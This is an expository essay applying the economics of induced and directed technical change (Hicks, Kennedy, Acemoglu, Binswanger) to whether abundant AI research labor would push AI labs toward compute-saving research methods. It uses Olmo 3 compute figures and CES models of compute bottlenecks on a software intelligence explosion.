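# Induced and Directed Technical Change Toward Compute-Saving AI Research Methods

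## Labor, compute and the question of substitution in AI research

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for methods that use less of it. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Directed technical change is a later family of models, developed mainly by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In these models, firms choose which input their inventions will make more productive according to what is profitable. Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) research, which uses two main inputs. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and judgement supplied by people or AI systems. Experimental compute is the computing power that runs the experiments.

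AI systems already do some of the labor of AI research. If they make that labor abundant while compute stays scarce, the two theories suggest that researchers will turn to methods that use less compute. How far they could reduce compute use matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without any growth in the stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the main objection to such forecasts and then argues against it. The objection is that machine learning is empirical, experiments require chips, and past some point adding AI researchers, however capable, makes no difference if the number of chips is fixed.

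### One project, in people and chip-hours

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes far more about its working methods than commercial developers do. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how the team chose the training text.

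The Olmo 3 team had to choose a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9 trillion, which included web pages, scientific papers and code. No one can work out the best proportions of topics such as chemistry and Python from first principles, so the team trained many small models on different mixes. Each had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Their rule of thumb was five models per category of text, or about 120 for the 24 topics of their web pages. They then fitted a regression that predicted test scores from the mix and used it to find the mix with the best predicted scores. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main phase. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each small run used about one two-millionth as much compute as that phase.

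The researchers' labor went into filtering the data, designing the swarm of small models, and building new tests, which were needed because models this small score no better than chance on many ordinary benchmarks. Their data also kept changing as they cleaned it, and each change in principle required a new swarm. They instead froze the existing mix, treated it as a single source, and tested only the new or altered sources against it. This took fewer runs, so it is a small but clear case of researchers' thought substituting for compute.

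To choose data for a later training phase of 100 billion tokens, the team tested each candidate dataset in a 10-billion-token run, half candidate data and half ordinary web text, and compared the result with a run of the same length on web text alone. Promising datasets went into full 100-billion-token trials, which the team ran in five major rounds.

Experiments that were cheap individually added up to a large budget. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data generation (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). Only 1.49 million of those hours produced the released models. The other 82.2% went to development: searches over training settings, failed runs, and ablations, which are runs that change one ingredient to measure its effect. For the later training phase and data mixing, development took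 97.5%. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use, development cost nearly $14 million and the final runs about $3 million. On the labor side, Ettinger and colleagues' paper has 67 authors.

Commercial companies divide their compute in much the same way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder also pays for synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it is experimental compute in the strict sense. These figures are shares of spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the calculation because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

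### The elasticity of substitution and the ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily the Olmo team could have traded researchers for GPU-hours. It is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Flatau (2002), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, traces the measure to Hicks's book.

Suppose the price of an hour of research labor halves relative to an hour of chip time. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the cheapest way to produce the same research uses about 41% more labor per unit of compute, but labor's share of total cost falls because the price drop outweighs the extra use. If σ is 2, the lab uses four times as much labor per unit of compute and labor's share rises. If σ is 1, the shares don't change. Labor and compute are called gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes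 when it is above one.

The usual formula for working with σ is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought applies it to AI research, with Y as the pace of software progress, K as compute and L as cognitive labor. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and ρ governs how well the inputs replace each other. A lab that minimizes cost adjusts its inputs until the last dollar spent on labor buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. If labor costs w and compute costs r, this condition works out as

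K/L = [(α/(1−α)) · (w/r)]^(1/(1−ρ))

The exponent, σ = 1/(1−ρ), is the percentage by which K/L rises when w/r rises by one percent. It is below one exactly when ρ is negative.

If K is fixed and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows without limit. The pace of progress then approaches [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ), or α^(1/ρ)·K, and no amount of labor can push it past that level. The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, with α = 0.5 and today's labor and compute each set to 1.

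| ρ | σ | 10× labor | 1,000× labor | 1,000,000× labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The last four rows differ little when labor grows tenfold, but greatly when it grows a millionfold. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely and holds that the choice within that range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since with a thousandfold increase the pace is already 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0. The −0.4 row is included because researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, borrowed an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing. It is unclear whether that estimate applies to AI research.

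The ceilings also depend heavily on α, which Forethought sets at 0.5 and treats as the less important parameter. If today's inputs are each counted as 1 and the lab minimizes cost, α equals compute's share of today's research spending. Raising α to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. A share of two thirds is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, although the remaining costs include the final training runs.

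The sign of ρ matters more than its exact size for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below one and compute is fixed, effective research effort has an upper bound. Progress can then explode only if each advance makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also have caused an explosion, a condition they consider implausible.

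All of this relies on the CES formula, which makes the strong assumption that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Forethought points out that economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. The table applies a constant σ over a factor of a million.

### Hicks's conjecture

In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks observed that most inventions save labor, and he found it hard to name clear cases other than wireless that save capital. He argued that a change in relative prices "is itself a spur to invention", and in particular to invention "directed to economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". In his account, capital in Europe had grown faster than labor for several centuries, which made labor relatively expensive and led inventors to work on saving it. He allowed that part of the pattern might be an illusion,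 because labor-saving machines cause the most social friction and so attract the most notice.

In AI research the prices would move the other way. If AI systems make a researcher-hour cheap, compute becomes relatively expensive even if its own price never changes, and under the conjecture inventions would then tend to save compute. Compute-saving technical change, defined by analogy with Hicks's capital-saving inventions, is a change in methods that raises the marginal product of labor (what one more unit of labor adds to output) relative to that of compute, with the quantities of both inputs held fixed.

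*The Theory of Wages* treats invention as only one of the ways a cheap input replaces an expensive one. Producers can also make more of the things that need little of the expensive input, or adopt known methods that were unprofitable at the old prices. An AI company could do all three. It could put more effort into improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. It could have someone check the design of every run and watch for reasons to stop it early, which is tedious work that may not be worth a highly paid engineer's time. It could also look for new methods.

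The short-run elasticity of substitution measures how well labor replaces compute when research methods are fixed, and the long-run elasticity measures how well it does so after methods have adjusted to the new mix of inputs. Economists' long-run estimates tend to be higher. Hicks explained that an invention that is profitable only at the new prices makes it easier to adjust to them, which amounts to a higher elasticity. He also thought that without invention the elasticity must eventually fall, because the best uses for the growing input run out. By that reasoning, a million automated researchers limited to today's methods would soon be doing work of little value.

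Hicks recognized that a change in prices may also prompt people to find a method that would have been profitable even at the old prices, had they known of it. The Olmo team's method of freezing the data mix may well be an example, since researchers would welcome fewer runs at almost any wage. A fall in the compute needed for a given result is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that relative prices caused it, because researchers might have found the same method anyway.

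### More from each chip, or less need of chips

A method that lets each GPU-hour do the work of two is compute-augmenting: the lab gets the same results as if it had twice the chips. In the formula, compute and labor each acquire a multiplier:

Y = [α(A_K·K)^ρ + (1−α)(A_L·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Whether such a change is also compute-saving depends on ρ, as the ratio of the two marginal products makes clear:

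(marginal product of L)/(marginal product of K) = ((1−α)/α) · (A_L/A_K)^ρ · (K/L)^(1−ρ)

When ρ is −0.4, doubling A_K raises the ratio of labor's marginal product to compute's by 32%. Research needs both inputs in this case, so making compute more productive raises the relative value of labor, and the change is biased toward saving compute. When ρ is +0.5, the same doubling lowers the ratio by 29%, because better compute can more easily replace labor, and the change is biased toward saving labor. At ρ = 0 there is no bias.

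An augmenting change raises the ceiling in proportion to the efficiency gain, but only a change in ρ can remove it. In the ρ = −0.4 case, doubling A_K doubles the ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3 times today's pace. A change in methods that raised ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 would lift the ceiling to 32 times today's pace, and one that raised ρ to zero would eliminate it.

Some argue that ordinary software progress already supplies the extra efficiency. Forethought says that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, meaning those close in scale to the largest current training runs, and that these grow along with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu formalise this reply by calculating the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by the compute of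 a frontier training run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Better algorithms raise the numerator and denominator by the same proportion, so only better extrapolation increases the result. A team that can trust experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's scale can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale, which is what the Olmo team was after with its tiny models. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ falls from well above one to about zero when they count near-frontier experiments instead of compute.

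### Labor that runs on compute

Unlike Hicks's workers, who did not run on capital, automated researchers run on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. Whitfill and Wu model the number of automated researchers a lab can run as its inference compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms and divided by the compute that one copy needs.

If a unit of compute costs r and yields n hours of automated research labor, each hour costs r/n, and the price of labor relative to compute is 1/n. Because r cancels out, a shortage that doubles the price of chips also doubles the price of automated researchers, and gives a fully automated lab no reason to use more labor and less compute. The incentive comes from a rise in n, which happens as models need less compute to run. If n rises a hundredfold, an hour of research labor takes a hundredth as much of the chip time that could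 have gone to experiments.

One complication is that current AI systems cannot do every research task, so human wages still enter the price of labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which yields more AI research input per unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Its model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute. A second complication is that whatever makes models cheaper to run may also make experiments cheaper. If both costs fell at the same rate, the price of a researcher-hour relative to an experiment would not change, and the incentive Hicks described would be absent. Labor gets relatively cheaper only if n grows faster than the efficiency of experiments. That is easy to believe for near-frontier experiments, which keep growing, but much less obvious for experiments of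 a fixed size.

Because both inputs come out of the same pool of chips, a fully automated lab has to decide how to divide it. Putting w/r = 1/n into the cost-minimizing condition gives

experimental compute / inference compute = (α/(1−α))^σ · n^(1−σ)

Suppose α = 0.5, the lab splits its compute evenly at n = 1, and n then rises a hundredfold. The lab should then give 79% of its compute to experiments if σ is 0.71, keep the even split if σ is 1, and put about 99% into running researchers if σ is 2. In the complementary case the ceiling remains but rises a little, because as n grows the lab can shift nearly all its compute to experiments, which at most doubles K.

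Researchers could therefore learn a lot about σ from good records of how labs divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to inference, and they call the existing evidence on substitutability inconclusive. They suggest randomizing the labor and compute that teams receive or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

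Compute is scarce here only relative to automated labor, which is assumed to grow faster. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If labor grew faster still, research methods might shift to save compute. That shift could be equivalent to having some extra chips, or it could bring ρ close enough to zero that the ceiling stopped mattering. The speed of the shift is also uncertain. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks, whereas human industries took years or decades. But new research methods have to be tested, and some of those tests will need scarce compute.

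## Theory: what decides which input new methods save

Hicks thought that inventors try to save whichever input has become expensive. In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that a firm has no obvious reason to do this. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986) set out his argument in their survey, *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*. A firm that minimizes cost has already adjusted its inputs until the last dollar spent on each yields the same output, so no input is expensive relative to what it contributes. An entrepreneur, Salter wrote, "is interested in reducing costs in total" and will welcome any saving. On this view, an AI company whose researchers have become cheap should value saving $1,000 of their time as much as saving $1,000 of chip time.

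Because a dollar saved on one input is worth a dollar saved on another, as Salter argued, a lab that cares only about total cost will choose the research that saves the most money for a given effort. Suppose a lab spends $8 million on compute and $2 million on labor, and the same research effort could cut its need for either by 10%. Cutting compute saves $800,000 and cutting labor saves $200,000, so the lab will work on compute.

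Part of the dispute was over what counts as existing technology. Salter included every design that engineers could produce with current scientific knowledge, even those nobody had yet drawn up. In his terms, a lab that used known statistics to devise a procedure needing less compute would be substituting labor for compute, without any technical change. Thirtle and Ruttan therefore regard his rejection of induced innovation as semantic, and the choice of label does not change the question of how far research methods would move.

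### Replies from the 1960s

Ahmad's 1966 reply was the most direct. As Thirtle and Ruttan explain, he considered all the production methods a firm could expect to develop with a given amount of research skill and time, and called the outer edge of this set the innovation possibility curve. The firm picks the method on the curve that is cheapest at current prices.

For example, suppose a lab can afford to develop one of three procedures for choosing training data, and all three would cost the same to develop. Chip time costs $2 an hour. The table gives the cost of each study the lab then runs.

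| Procedure | Labor per study | Chip time per study | Cost, labor at $100/hour | Cost, labor at $10/hour | Cost, labor at $1/hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, little design | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | $3,000 | $2,100 | $2,010 |
| Fewer runs, more design | 30 hours | 500 hours | $4,000 | $1,300 | $1,030 |
| Few runs, careful design | 100 hours | 250 hours | $10,500 | $1,500 | $600 |

The lab develops the first procedure when labor costs $100 an hour, the second at $10 and the third at $1. It compares only total costs, as Salter said it would, yet ends up with a method that saves compute.

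Ahmad also warned that the whole curve can shift unevenly as knowledge advances. If progress in machine learning happens to produce mainly compute-intensive methods, labs could use more compute per result even as compute becomes more expensive relative to other inputs.

Kennedy (1964), in *Induced Bias in Innovation and the Theory of Distribution*, worked with rates of improvement instead of particular methods. He assumed that a firm can make one input more productive faster only by improving the other more slowly, and the curve describing this trade-off became known as the innovation possibility frontier. If g_K and g_L are the yearly improvements in the productivity of compute and labor, and s_K and s_L are the two inputs' shares of total cost, then unit cost falls at the rate

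s_K·g_K + s_L·g_L

The firm chooses the point on the frontier where this sum is largest. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, and the firm could improve either input by 10% a year if it ignored the other. With equal cost shares, it improves each by 7.1%. If compute makes up two thirds of its costs, it improves compute by 8.9% and labor by 4.5%.

In Kennedy's theory, cheaper labor shifts research toward improving compute only if the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, because labor's share of cost falls only in that case.

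Samuelson (1965), in *A Theory of Induced Innovation along Kennedy-Weizsäcker Lines*, helped build Kennedy's frontier into the standard model of economic growth. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, reviews this work and explains why its results depend on σ. When σ is below one, making compute more productive reduces compute's share of cost, which weakens the incentive to keep improving its productivity, and the system stabilizes. When σ is above one, the same improvement raises compute's share and strengthens the incentive, so research keeps moving further in one direction.

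### What the frontier lacked

William Nordhaus criticized the frontier in 1973, after Samuelson himself had voiced doubts. The theory was supposed to explain technical change from within the economy, but it took the frontier as given. It also assumed that past improvements don't affect how hard future ones are. Under that assumption, a lab that had already cut its compute needs by 90% could make the next 10% cut as easily as the first. Nordhaus argued that an input's productivity gets harder to raise as it nears some limit.

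Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, reached a similar conclusion from how plant breeders work. Breeders try many seed varieties and keep the best. Each extra trial adds less to the expected best yield, so each further gain of the same size takes many more trials. Binswanger concluded that real research could not produce a stable frontier and that economists should abandon the concept.

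Another problem is that Kennedy's firm maximizes the immediate rate at which its costs fall, when one would expect it to maximize profit over time. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why the theorists of the 1960s did not assume that firms maximize profit. Doubling a firm's compute and labor doubles its output, but doubling the productivity of both inputs as well quadruples it. A firm that takes market prices as given and controls its own technology would then want to grow without limit, so the profit-maximizing problem has no sensible solution and a competitive market cannot survive.

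### Acemoglu's model

By the 1990s economists were getting around this problem by assuming that specialized inventors hold monopolies on their inventions and sell them to competing producers, who take the available technology as given. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) used this assumption to let inventors choose which input to make more productive. The model covers any two inputs. Here K is compute and L is cognitive labor, and the "machines" that inventors sell can be thought of as research tools. Some tools, such as a better coding environment, make researchers more productive, while others, such as a program that schedules experiments with less idle time, get more out of chips.

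The economy makes one product with labor and another with compute, and combines them into a final good. The labor-made product sells at price p_L, and its output is

Y_L = (1/(1−β)) · [sum over all labor tools of x^(1−β)] · L^β

Here x is the quantity used of each tool and β is a number between 0 and 1. A_L is the number of different labor tools, which measures how far technology has augmented labor. The compute-made product has the same form, with price p_K, quantity K and A_K tools. Acemoglu's lecture notes for the MIT course *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024) derive the result as follows.

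First comes the profit on a tool. Producers buy more of each labor tool when their product sells for more and when they employ more labor. Each inventor charges a fixed markup over the cost of making the tool. With units chosen so that the tool's price is 1 and its cost is 1−β, the inventor earns β on each one sold. Total profits per tool are

π_L = β · p_L^(1/β) · L  and  π_K = β · p_K^(1/β) · K

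Dividing one by the other gives

π_K/π_L = (p_K/p_L)^(1/β) · (K/L)

The first term on the right is the price effect: inventors favor the input whose product is more expensive, usually because that input is scarce. The second is the market-size effect: they favor the input whose tools will have more users. When labor becomes abundant relative to compute, the first term rises and the second falls.

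The next step finds the prices. The compute-made product is dear when there is little of it, and its supply depends on both the amount of compute and the tools available:

(p_K/p_L)^(1/β) ∝ [(A_K·K)/(A_L·L)]^(−1/σ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting this into the profit ratio gives

π_K/π_L ∝ (A_K/A_L)^(−1/σ) · (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Finally, inventors can choose which kind of tool to work on. Acemoglu assumes that a dollar of research buys a fixed number of new tools of either kind. If compute tools earn more per research dollar, inventors develop only those until they have driven the extra profit away. In the long run the profit ratio therefore returns to a constant, which requires

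A_L/A_K ∝ (L/K)^(σ−1)

This is the version without state dependence, in which past work on one input doesn't make further work on it any easier. (With strong state dependence and a high σ, research can lock in to whichever input had a head start.)

### A hundredfold rise in labor

Suppose that AI systems raise the amount of cognitive labor per unit of compute 100-fold and that σ is 0.7. If the set of tools stays fixed, the price effect multiplies the profit on compute tools relative to labor tools by 100^(1/0.7), or about 720. The market-size effect divides it by 100, because the market for each compute tool shrinks by that factor relative to the market for each labor tool. Together, the two effects make compute tools about 7.2 times as profitable as before, relative to labor tools.

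Inventors respond by developing compute tools. Each new tool makes the compute-made product a little more plentiful, which reduces the advantage. The advantage disappears when A_K/A_L has risen by a factor of 100^0.3, or about 4. If A_K doubled every year, this would take two years, and in the model nobody would improve labor's productivity until then.

If σ is 2, the price effect is only tenfold because labor can more easily replace compute. The market-size effect still divides by 100, so labor tools become one-tenth as profitable relative to compute tools, and A_L/A_K eventually falls 100-fold.

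It may look as if the model predicts compute-saving methods when σ is 0.7 and the reverse when σ is 2. In fact it predicts compute-saving methods in both cases. What counts is labor's marginal product relative to compute's at given quantities, and technology enters that ratio as (A_L/A_K)^ρ, or (A_L/A_K)^((σ−1)/σ). Substituting the long-run result gives

effect of new methods on labor's relative marginal product = (L/K)^((σ−1)²/σ)

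The exponent contains a square, so it cannot be negative. When σ is below one, the price effect is stronger and research augments compute. When σ is above one, the market-size effect is stronger and research augments labor. Either change raises labor's relative value. The table shows the results of a 100-fold rise in L/K at several elasticities.

| σ | Price effect on relative profit from compute tools | Price and market size together | Eventual change in A_K/A_L | Effect of new methods on labor's relative marginal product |
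|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ×10,000 | ×100 | ×10 | ×10 |
| 0.70 | ×720 | ×7.2 | ×4.0 | ×1.8 |
| 0.83 | ×251 | ×2.5 | ×2.2 | ×1.2 |
| 1.00 | ×100 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 1.50 | ×22 | ×0.22 | ×0.10 | ×2.2 |
| 2.00 | ×10 | ×0.10 | ×0.01 | ×10 |

An increase in an input's relative supply always induces technical change biased toward that input, a result Acemoglu calls weak equilibrium bias. Strong equilibrium bias means that the induced change also outweighs the direct effect of the input's greater abundance, so its relative marginal product rises. With both effects included, labor's relative marginal product is proportional to (L/K)^(σ−2), so strong bias requires σ above 2.

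With σ at 0.7, AI researchers would still lose value relative to chips as the number of researchers grew. Labor's relative marginal product would fall about 400-fold after methods adjusted, compared with 720-fold if methods stayed the same. Because adjustment makes the fall smaller, the model implies a higher elasticity of substitution in the long run than in the short run.

The size of the bias depends heavily on σ and is small when σ is near one. Forethought's preferred range for AI research corresponds to σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a hundredfold rise in relative labor would lead to new methods that raise labor's relative marginal product by at most 17%. Forecasters who think σ is close to one should expect little of this bias, but they also have less reason to worry about the bottleneck.

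At 0.7 the change matters more. With α at 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of software progress is about 5 times today's pace, and a hundredfold rise in labor with unchanged methods raises the pace to 3.7 times today's. If A_K then rises fourfold while A_L stays constant, the pace reaches about 12 times today's, and the ceiling rises to 20 times but does not disappear.

In the model, tools can only augment inputs. Acemoglu's 2014 paper describes a later generalization that also allows technologies to change σ, and in which the link between an input's supply and the bias of technology still holds. This result doesn't imply that inventors would raise σ enough to remove the ceiling.

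### A company that invents for its own use

Acemoglu built the model to explain economy-wide patterns, such as why new technologies replaced skilled artisans in the early nineteenth century and favored educated workers in the late twentieth. An AI company, by contrast, invents research methods mainly for its own researchers, sells no machines, and often sets no internal price on its experiments. In the 2014 paper, Acemoglu stresses that the model works because inventors and users are different firms, so we first need to check whether the direction formula still holds when they are the same firm.

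It does if the company's compute and labor are fixed for the time being. Improving A_K by 1% then speeds up research by s_K percent, and improving A_L by 1% speeds it up by s_L percent, where

s_K/s_L = (r/w) · (K/L)

Here r is how much one more hour of chip time would add to the company's progress, and w is how much one more hour of labor would add. The ratio r/w corresponds to the price effect, and it can differ greatly from the ratio of market prices if the company can't buy more chips quickly. The ratio K/L corresponds to the market-size effect, since a method that saves a tenth of the chip time in each experiment is worth more to a company that uses more chip time. When L/K rises 100-fold with σ at 0.7, r/w rises 720-fold and K/L falls 100-fold, as in Acemoglu's market.

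If each extra unit of A_K or A_L also costs a fixed amount to develop, the company's best choice satisfies the same formula, A_L/A_K ∝ (L/K)^(σ−1). The runaway growth that troubled theorists in the 1960s doesn't arise, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can't respond to a better method by doubling all its inputs. Over several years it can buy more chips, so the result is most reliable for short periods.

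*The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* (Christian, 1993) defines an innovator's profit as the production cost that a new process saves, minus the cost of the research. An AI company can measure its gain the same way, or as extra progress from the same budget. Acemoglu's inventors collect only a markup, but the markup is the same for both kinds of tool and cancels out of the ratio. Removing it may therefore change how much the company invents without changing the direction of its research.

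Christian finds that when an input becomes more expensive, a firm that has adjusted its research uses less of that input per unit of output, provided research can affect its use. Suppose a lab chose method X at the old prices and method Y after the price of compute rose. At the old prices, X cost no more than Y in total, including research costs. If Y used more compute than X, the price rise would have increased Y's cost by more than X's, and the lab would not have switched. The result holds for any number of inputs, and even when different lines of research affect one another.

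Christian also finds that firms with more output spend more on research into their methods. A method costs about the same to invent however widely a company uses it. A method that saved a tenth of the chip time the Olmo 3 team used for development would have been worth about $1.4 million. A company with a hundred times that development budget would gain a hundred times as much from the same method, so the largest AI companies have the most to gain from inventing methods of either kind.

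### Where the company differs from the model

Binswanger shows that new methods can use less compute per result without shifting the balance of methods toward saving compute. In his model, a firm does research before building a new plant. It has two lines of research, one that mainly saves labor and one that mainly saves capital, though each saves some of both. The firm bases its research on the total cost of each input over the plant's life, including expected future costs, and not on the input's price alone.

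In Binswanger's numerical example, labor and capital at first cost the same in total, and research cuts the need for each by 42%. When labor costs twice as much as capital, research cuts labor needs by 60.8% and capital needs by 58.5%. When labor costs six times as much, the cuts are 72.3% and 71.3%. As labor's cost rises from two to six times capital's, the firm saves more labor, but the gap between the labor and capital cuts shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 1. This happens because the mainly labor-saving line of research runs into diminishing returns, so the firm also does more of the other line, which saves some labor too.

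Hicks's prediction therefore may not hold for a firm that can spend freely on research. In Binswanger's model, it always holds when the research budget is fixed, because the firm can then expand one line of research only by cutting the other. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, also assumed a fixed research budget and found that the best direction depends on the firm's initial technology, relative input prices, and the relative costs of different kinds of technical change.

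Binswanger's third case is closer to an AI company's situation. A firm has one limited budget for research and capital equipment, and that budget doesn't cover labor. Capital-saving research returns part of its cost to the budget because the firm then needs less equipment, while labor-saving research returns none. The firm therefore favors capital-saving research even when both inputs cost the same and the technical possibilities are balanced. Similarly, an AI company's experiments on research methods use the same scarce chips as its other experiments, and any chip time the new methods save can be used for further experiments. A chip shortage could therefore push a company toward compute-saving methods more strongly than cost shares alone would suggest. The parallel is weaker for a fully automated lab because its labor also runs on those chips.

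The more serious difficulty is that in Acemoglu's model, inventors pay for both kinds of tool in the same final good, so the relative cost of developing them never changes. AI companies invent methods with labor and compute, and the balance between those inputs is shifting. Testing whether small experiments predict large ones may take many training runs, while writing better software for automated researchers may take mostly labor. Cheap labor would then make labor-augmenting inventions cheaper relative to compute-augmenting ones.

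In Acemoglu's formula, a change in relative invention costs enters with an exponent of σ. At σ = 0.7, the fourfold shift toward compute-augmenting technology would vanish if the cost of labor-augmenting inventions fell by a factor of 7.2 relative to compute-augmenting ones. If it fell by a factor of ten, A_K/A_L would fall by about a fifth, and at this elasticity the new methods would save labor instead of compute. After a hundredfold rise in labor, a tenfold change in relative costs doesn't seem far-fetched. But making automated researchers more capable often means training models, which also takes a lot of compute. The theory doesn't determine which kind of invention needs more compute, so the answer has to come from evidence about AI research.

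### Publication and imitation

In Acemoglu's model, inventors hold perpetual, fully enforced patents. AI companies have much less protection for their research methods. Some teams publish them, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. When a rival copies a method, the company that paid to develop it still has lower costs but loses some of its lead, which may be what it values most.

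If imitation reduces the inventor's gain from every method by the same fraction, it reduces the amount of invention without changing its direction. The direction changes only when one kind of method is easier to copy than another. A better way to design small experiments may be describable in a page, whereas software built around a company's private models is of limited use without them. Companies may well therefore keep less of the gain from saving compute.

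If developers kept half as large a fraction of the gain from compute-augmenting methods as from labor-augmenting ones, A_K/A_L would be 38% lower than under equal protection, with σ at 0.7. If this difference had always existed, a hundredfold rise in labor relative to compute would still raise the ratio fourfold, from the lower starting point. The response would differ only if the ease with which methods spread also changed. For example, if automated researchers became good at copying published compute-saving methods just as labor became abundant, and the fraction of the gain developers kept from those methods fell by half, the ratio would rise about 2.5-fold.

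Imitation also lets some people use the results of research whose direction others chose. Acemoglu's 2014 paper describes a model, developed with Fabrizio Zilibotti, in which rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy it without paying. Because inventors earn nothing from poor countries, they design technologies for the skilled workforces of rich ones, and these technologies are partly unsuited to the countries that copy them. If the companies with the most chips did most of the inventing in AI, their methods might be similarly unsuited to laboratories with few chips.

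In AI, methods can also be copied in the other direction, from groups with little compute to large companies. A university group with few chips has more labor per unit of compute than a large company. When σ is below one, the direction formula implies that such a group should put more of its effort into compute-augmenting methods. If it publishes them, large companies get them almost free and have less reason to develop their own. A company's methods could then come to save compute even though its own researchers had done little work on saving it.

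## Theory: why substitution can be easier in the long run

In Acemoglu's model, labor replaces compute a little more easily once methods have adjusted, with the elasticity of substitution rising from 0.7 in the short run to 0.77 in the long run. Economists have reached the same conclusion from different starting points, but they disagree about how far the elasticity rises. For AI research, it matters most whether the elasticity reaches one, because below that the ceiling on the pace of progress remains.

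### More ways to adjust

The most general argument is the LeChatelier principle, which Samuelson brought into economics from chemistry in the 1940s. It holds that a firm responds at least as strongly to a price change when it can adjust more things. Suppose the price of labor falls from $100 an hour to $10 for the lab that had three possible procedures for choosing training data. If the lab can't leave its original procedure, each study costs $900 less but uses the same amount of labor. If it can switch to the second procedure, each study costs $1,700 less and uses three times as much labor.

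The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers. At the old prices the existing procedure is the cheapest, so being able to switch doesn't lower a lab's costs. At any other prices, a lab that can switch has costs no higher than those of a lab that can't. If we plot cost against the price of labor, the curve for the lab that can switch therefore bends at least as sharply at the old prices. The slope of that curve is the amount of labor the lab uses, so its use of labor must change at least as fast as the price changes from there.

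This proof covers only small price changes, not a hundredfold one. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended the result to large changes, provided that the firm's adjustments reinforce one another throughout. A lab would meet this condition if more labor always made careful experimental design more worthwhile, and careful design always made extra labor more useful.

In his lecture notes, Acemoglu compares the principle to his own model, where technology is what adjusts slowly. He adds that the response in his model comes from changes across a whole market, whereas Samuelson's firm takes prices as given. *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (Acemoglu, 2007) examines how general the response is. If new technologies can only augment inputs, there is always weak equilibrium bias toward the more plentiful input. This can fail with a wider menu of technologies, and the paper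 notes that it is easy to construct examples in which the new technology is biased against the input that became abundant. Absolute bias, meaning that the new technology raises the abundant input's own marginal product, holds more generally.

Suppose automated researchers become so cheap that an AI lab adopts a method in which they propose thousands of changes to a training procedure and test each one in a separate run. An extra hour of labor might then add 20% more to progress than it did under the old method, because the lab has a use for every idea. An extra hour of chip time might add 50% more, because so many ideas are waiting for a test. The method is absolutely biased toward labor, as the general theorem requires, but it raises the value of compute even more. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to establish that abundant labor will lead to compute-saving methods.

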